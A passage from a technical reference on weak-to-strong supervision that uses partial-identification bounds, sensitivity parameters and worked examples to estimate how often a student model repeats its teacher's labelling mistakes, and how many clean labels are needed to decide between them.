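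Data can also be present but wrong. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), the working paper behind their 1995 article, shows that if an event makes up a share Q of the data and at most a share λ is wrong, the event's true share lies between Q − λ and Q + λ. Horowitz and Manski applied this to US household incomes in 1989. Official figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but up to 12.1% of households had given no answer or an incomplete one, and the Census Bureau had estimated what was missing. The true share was therefore between 39.4% and 63.6%, and the median income was between about $22,000 and $37,000.

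Robust statistics, the subject of the previous section, deals with how far errors could push an estimate before any data are seen. Horowitz and Manski work out what remains possible once the data are in, which rules out some of the worst cases. For example, even a little contamination can push an average arbitrarily far, but given the observed data and a limit on the error rate, the average of the correct values lies in a finite range if the probability of an error doesn't depend on the true value.

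The usual complaint is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data establish. As a practical compromise, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 review, suggests starting with the range that the data alone allow, then adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

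### The share of mistakes the student repeats

Suppose a task has two possible labels, the teacher errs on 25% of examples, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 30%. Let J be the share of examples that both get wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

0.30 = (0.25 − J) + (student's error − J), which gives student's error = 0.05 + 2J.

Suppose that in a binary task the teacher mislabels 25% of examples and the student disagrees with the teacher on 30%. If J is the share of examples that both get wrong, the student's error is 0.05 + 2J. Without further assumptions, J can be anything from 0 to 0.25, so the student's error lies between 5% and 55%. Horowitz and Manski's bounds give the same range with Q = 0.30 and λ = 0.25. If the student's mistakes are independent of the teacher's, as in co-training, its error is 10%.

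The student beats its teacher only if J is below 0.10, meaning that it repeats fewer than 40% of the teacher's mistakes. In general, the breakdown value for this share is 1 − m/(2α), where α is the teacher's error and m is the misfit. The table treats the repeated share as a sensitivity parameter, a number we vary because we can't estimate it. This analysis and the calculations for hypothetical cases in the rest of the section are this reference's own.

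| What we assume | Student's error | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 30% disagreement | 0% to 100% | −30 to +30 |
| The teacher errs on 25% | 5% to 55% | −30 to +20 |
| Also, the student repeats at most half of the mistakes | 5% to 30% | −5 to +20 |
| Also, the student repeats at most 30% of them | 5% to 20% | +5 to +20 |
| The student's mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's | 10% | +15 |

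The table, read from the bottom up, follows the procedure of Masten and Poirier, who start from an assumption that gives a single answer and gradually relax it until it is gone. The conclusion that the student is better still holds when the repeated share rises from 10% to 40%, but it is more sensitive to the teacher's error rate. If the teacher errs on only 20% of examples, the breakdown value falls to 25%. If it errs on 15% or less, no student that disagrees with the teacher this often can be better.

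The expansion theorem of Lang and colleagues can also be read as a limit on the share of mistakes that the student repeats. In this example, it keeps that share below 40% when c is above 0.75. In their movie-review results, the student repeated about 14% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, below the breakdown value of 45%, and about 59% on positive reviews, slightly above the breakdown value of 56%. These shares are approximate because the published misfits and errors may come from different training runs.

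With more than two labels, the student and teacher can give different wrong answers to the same example. The student's error is then 0.05, plus twice the share of examples on which they give the same wrong answer, plus the share on which they give different wrong answers. A student that never gives the same wrong answer as its teacher can therefore be wrong on almost 80% of the examples its teacher gets wrong and still have a lower overall error than the teacher.

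A developer may have to choose between the two models before anyone knows J. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one. With no limit on the repeated share, the student could fall 30 points short of the teacher, and the teacher could fall 20 points short of the student, so the teacher is the better choice under this rule. Sending a random 40% of examples to the student and the rest to the teacher would limit the shortfall to 12 points. If we can rule out repeated shares above one half, the student could fall only 5 points short, which makes it the better choice under the rule even though the data don't prove that it is the better model.

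### Bounds from several weak labels

Several weak labels per example can narrow the range. Maia Polo and colleagues use unlabelled data to measure how often the student gives each answer for each combination of weak labels, and a label model to estimate how often each combination goes with each true label. Neither source shows which examples the student gets right, so they compute the highest and lowest accuracy compatible with both. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, a term for limits on a joint distribution when only the separate distributions are known.

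Take 100 reviews with the same pattern of votes. According to the label model, 80 are positive, and the student labels 90 positive. At best, the 10 reviews it labels negative are all negative, and it makes 10 mistakes. At worst, those 10 are all positive, and it makes 30 mistakes. Its accuracy on these reviews is therefore between 70% and 90%. Averaging the limits over all patterns gives the range for the whole dataset.

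With two classes, the range is never wider than twice the error rate of the label model's best guesses. If a single teacher is wrong 25% of the time, the range can be up to 50 points wide, which matches the width found above. For more classes, and for measures such as precision and recall, Maia Polo and colleagues find the bounds by convex optimisation. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of input features.

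The experiments tested the method on standard datasets, including AG News (news articles in four categories) and SemEval (a language task with nine classes). The label model came either from true labels or from Snorkel, a tool that estimates it from the votes.

| Dataset and label model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, from true labels | 46% | 95% | 80% |
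| AG News, from Snorkel | 42% | 90% | 76% |
| SemEval, from true labels | 54% | 78% | 72% |
| SemEval, from Snorkel | 36% | 70% | 56% |

All four ranges contain the actual accuracy, but they are 24 to 49 points wide. They can still help with choosing a model. When Maia Polo and colleagues picked the network with the best lower bound, it reached an F-score of 0.96 at spotting commercials and 0.76 at spotting tennis rallies. Picking by performance on 100 true labels gave 0.91 and 0.71. On three text datasets, the two methods did about equally well. The label models used the true frequency of each class, so the experiments still relied on some information from true labels.

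More votes help only if they are informative. For a task on spam comments, Maia Polo and colleagues obtained three votes per comment by prompting the language model Llama 2 in different ways, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful. Adding the five best votes from a public benchmark narrowed and raised the range, while adding random votes did neither.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that if the label model's probabilities are off by at most δ, each bound moves by at most a constant times δ, and that constant is 1 for two-class accuracy. But δ can be large. In the earlier example of two supervisors who share half their answers, the label model gave the pair's answer a 97% chance of being right when the true figure was 57%. If a student always sides with the pair, the lower and upper bounds on its accuracy on those examples are both 97%, so someone who sees only the width of the range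 would think the accuracy was known exactly.

### Why unlabelled data cannot rank teachers

For numerical answers, *Accuracy Is Not Value* derives exactly what unlabelled data cannot determine, assuming squared error and a linear student. As "When the student cannot represent the truth" explains, a student that projects onto its class absorbs only the part of the teacher's error that lies inside the class. The student's error is that part plus A, the lowest error it could achieve.

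Errors that the student rejects lower the teacher's accuracy without harming the student. A teacher with an error of 0.30, of which the student absorbs 0.05, is therefore better to learn from than a teacher with an error of 0.10 that the student absorbs completely. Even if we know the size of every teacher's error and how the errors overlap, the student's error can be anywhere between A and A plus the teacher's error. The weights that make the teachers' combined answer most accurate can be far from the best weights for the student. In one simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

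The paper's main example has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Teacher 1 answers 2u + z + v, and teacher 2 answers −2u + z − v. Each teacher has a student that can use u and z but not v. The true answer is either u/2 + v or −u/2 − v. Which one is true affects the errors of both teachers and both students, but not the answers they give.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
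|---|---|---|
| Error of teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Error of teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |

The gain is a poor guide to choosing a teacher here, because under either truth the student that improves on its teacher is much worse than the one that doesn't. Training on a mixture of the two teachers is better than training on either alone. The best mixture gives a weight of 5/8 to the more accurate teacher and 3/8 to the other, for a student error of 2. If we guess wrong about which teacher is more accurate, the error is 3. Without clean labels, the safest choice is equal weights, which give an error of 2.25 under both truths.

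These are very poor teachers, since always answering 0 would have an error of only 1.25. The example therefore shows what unlabelled data can hide, but not how often this happens with real teachers. The ambiguity is also easy to resolve. The gains depend on the average of the product of the truth and v, and the best weights depend on the average of the product of the truth and u. If we know that the truth is one of these two functions, a single accurate clean label is enough to identify it, because the truth multiplied by v is always positive in one case and always negative in the other.

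### When the teacher's training is known

Sometimes a developer knows how the teacher learned. If the teacher is the best linear fit to the truth on a known set of features, its answers reveal the part of the truth that those features can express, and only the rest remains unknown.

Suppose a film review's score is words + h × tone, where words and tone are uncorrelated features with variance 1 and h is an unknown number. The teacher uses only words and gets that part right, so its error is h². The student has a single feature, the sum of words and tone, so its best fit to the teacher is ½(words + tone). The student's error is ¼ + (h − ½)², so its gain over the teacher is h − ½. The student is therefore better when h is greater than ½, but the teacher's labels don't depend on h, so nobody can tell from them whether it is.

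*Accuracy Is Not Value* uses the term "leakage" for the part of the student's answer that lies in directions no teacher has access to, here ½ × tone. It proves that unlabelled data determine every gain if and only if no student has leakage, and that they determine the best weights if and only if all students have the same leakage. One can therefore know the best mixture of teachers without knowing whether the student trained on that mixture will beat it.

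A label model recovers less. If there are at least three teachers, and each teacher's noise is unrelated to the other teachers' students, unlabelled data determine everything needed to choose the weights except one number, but they don't determine the gains. Neither approach suits language models well, because nobody can write down what a language model's labels would be for every possible truth, and unlabelled data can't confirm the condition on the noise.

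### What clean labels are worth

Clean labels can be used to estimate the missing averages, and the number needed depends on the decision rather than on the size of the student. Suppose the misfit and the gain are both 0.04 and typical labels have a magnitude of 1. By the paper's formula, establishing with 95% confidence that the gain is positive takes about 740 clean labels. Establishing the same for a gain half as large would take four times as many.

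Checking many gains at once can require more labels. In simulations, going from 2 gains to 256 raised the number of labels needed from 175 to 749 when the parts the students rejected were unrelated, but barely raised it when they were identical.

Having to choose the teachers' weights from clean labels often adds little to the expected loss. With k teachers and n clean labels of typical size 1, imperfect weights add at most about (k − 1)/n. For eight teachers and 700 clean labels, that is 0.01, even if the student has thousands of features. Knowing how the teachers learned can reduce the added loss further.

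With enough clean labels, the weak ones become unnecessary. Suppose the truth varies along about 500 independent directions, the noise in the clean labels has a variance of 1, and the best mixture of eight teachers leaves the student 0.1 above its lowest possible error. With fewer than about 4,900 clean labels, combining them with weak labels then beats any method that uses only the clean ones. With more, clean labels alone may do better. Maia Polo and colleagues cite research which found that, in practice, the success of weakly supervised classifiers often depended on a few clean labels used for validation, and that training directly on those labels worked about as well.

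The theorems in *Accuracy Is Not Value* cover only squared error and a linear student that trains in the same way on every mixture of labels, so they don't apply if a new stopping time is chosen for each mixture. They apply to full finetuning only as long as the network behaves like a linear model. The comparison with clean labels alone is exact only for Gaussian features, and all the experiments use simulated data.

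In two-class tasks, clean labels are most useful where the teacher and student disagree, because the student is more accurate than the teacher exactly when it is right in more than half of those cases. Checking this doesn't require knowing the teacher's error rate. If the student is right in two thirds of disagreements, checking 32 of them would put its share of correct answers about two standard errors above one half. If the two disagree on 30% of examples, finding 32 disagreements would take about 107 randomly chosen examples. But if the student is right in only 55% of disagreements, about 400 of them must be checked for the same margin of two standard errors.

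### Choosing a plausible limit on repeated mistakes

Without clean labels for the task, a limit on the repeated share has to come from elsewhere. Researchers in causal inference face the same problem with factors that their data don't record. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Black patients who would die of COVID-19 without treatment were less likely to receive the drug Paxlovid than White or Asian patients in the same position. Doctors may have relied on signs of risk that the records don't contain, and with no limit on the influence of those signs, the data were consistent with any answer.

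They therefore introduced a sensitivity parameter, γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, it limits the ratio between the chances of treatment for those who would die untreated and for those who would not. The disparity remained for any γ up to 1.11 in the comparison with White patients and up to 1.21 in the comparison with Asian patients. Since γ can't be estimated, they treated diabetes as the hidden factor for comparison and found that it changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden factor would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the disparity, though only slightly more in the comparison with White patients.

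*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison between hidden and measured factors into its assumption by limiting the hidden factor's influence to some multiple of a measured factor's. Researchers can then report the multiple at which the conclusion fails, but they must still justify the choice of comparison. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that measured factors imply no limit on a hidden one unless we assume they are alike in the relevant way. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example in which the informal comparison understates the bias even though the researcher correctly judges the hidden factor's relative strength.

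To measure how often a student repeats human supervisors' mistakes, researchers could have people label tasks with known answers under realistic conditions, train a student on those labels, and count how many of the mistakes it repeats. Some published results already give rough upper limits, because a student can't repeat more mistakes than it makes. In the image experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the linear student repeated at most about 7% of a single worker's mistakes on CIFAR-10N and 42% on CIFAR-100N, assuming that workers err equally often on training and test images. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, students were wrong on 28% of the questions that their teacher got wrong and a copy of the student trained on true labels got right.

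These figures vary too much to support a single limit. They also come from tasks that people can check, where more of the mistakes may be slips. When people err because a task is beyond them, their mistakes may follow a pattern that the student can learn. Researchers could look for this by grouping the audited tasks according to how hard the labellers found them. If the repeated share rises towards the breakdown value on the hardest tasks, a limit based on the average task would be too optimistic for tasks that nobody can check.

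Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, but only for some cases. A computer program may show faults after a reviewer approves it, while a rejected program never runs. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study this problem using the example of bail, where a judge's refusal prevents anyone from learning whether the defendant would have reoffended. If cases go to judges at random, a lenient judge's decisions reveal outcomes that a strict judge's would have hidden. Chen and colleagues derive a classifier's exact error rate under an assumption they consider too strong, and the narrowest possible range for that rate without it.

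The same idea can narrow the range for a human supervisor's error rate. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 60% of programs, and a tenth of those (6% of all programs) turn out to be faulty. We don't know how many of the rejected 40% were sound, so the reviewer's error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Now suppose a lenient reviewer, who receives programs at random from the same pool, approves 90%, and a fifth of those (18% of all programs) turn out to be faulty. Between 18% and 28% of all programs must then be faulty. The strict reviewer approves only 6%, so the other 12% to 22% are among the 40% rejected. The remaining 18% to 28% are sound programs wrongly rejected, which puts the strict reviewer's error rate between 24% and 34%.
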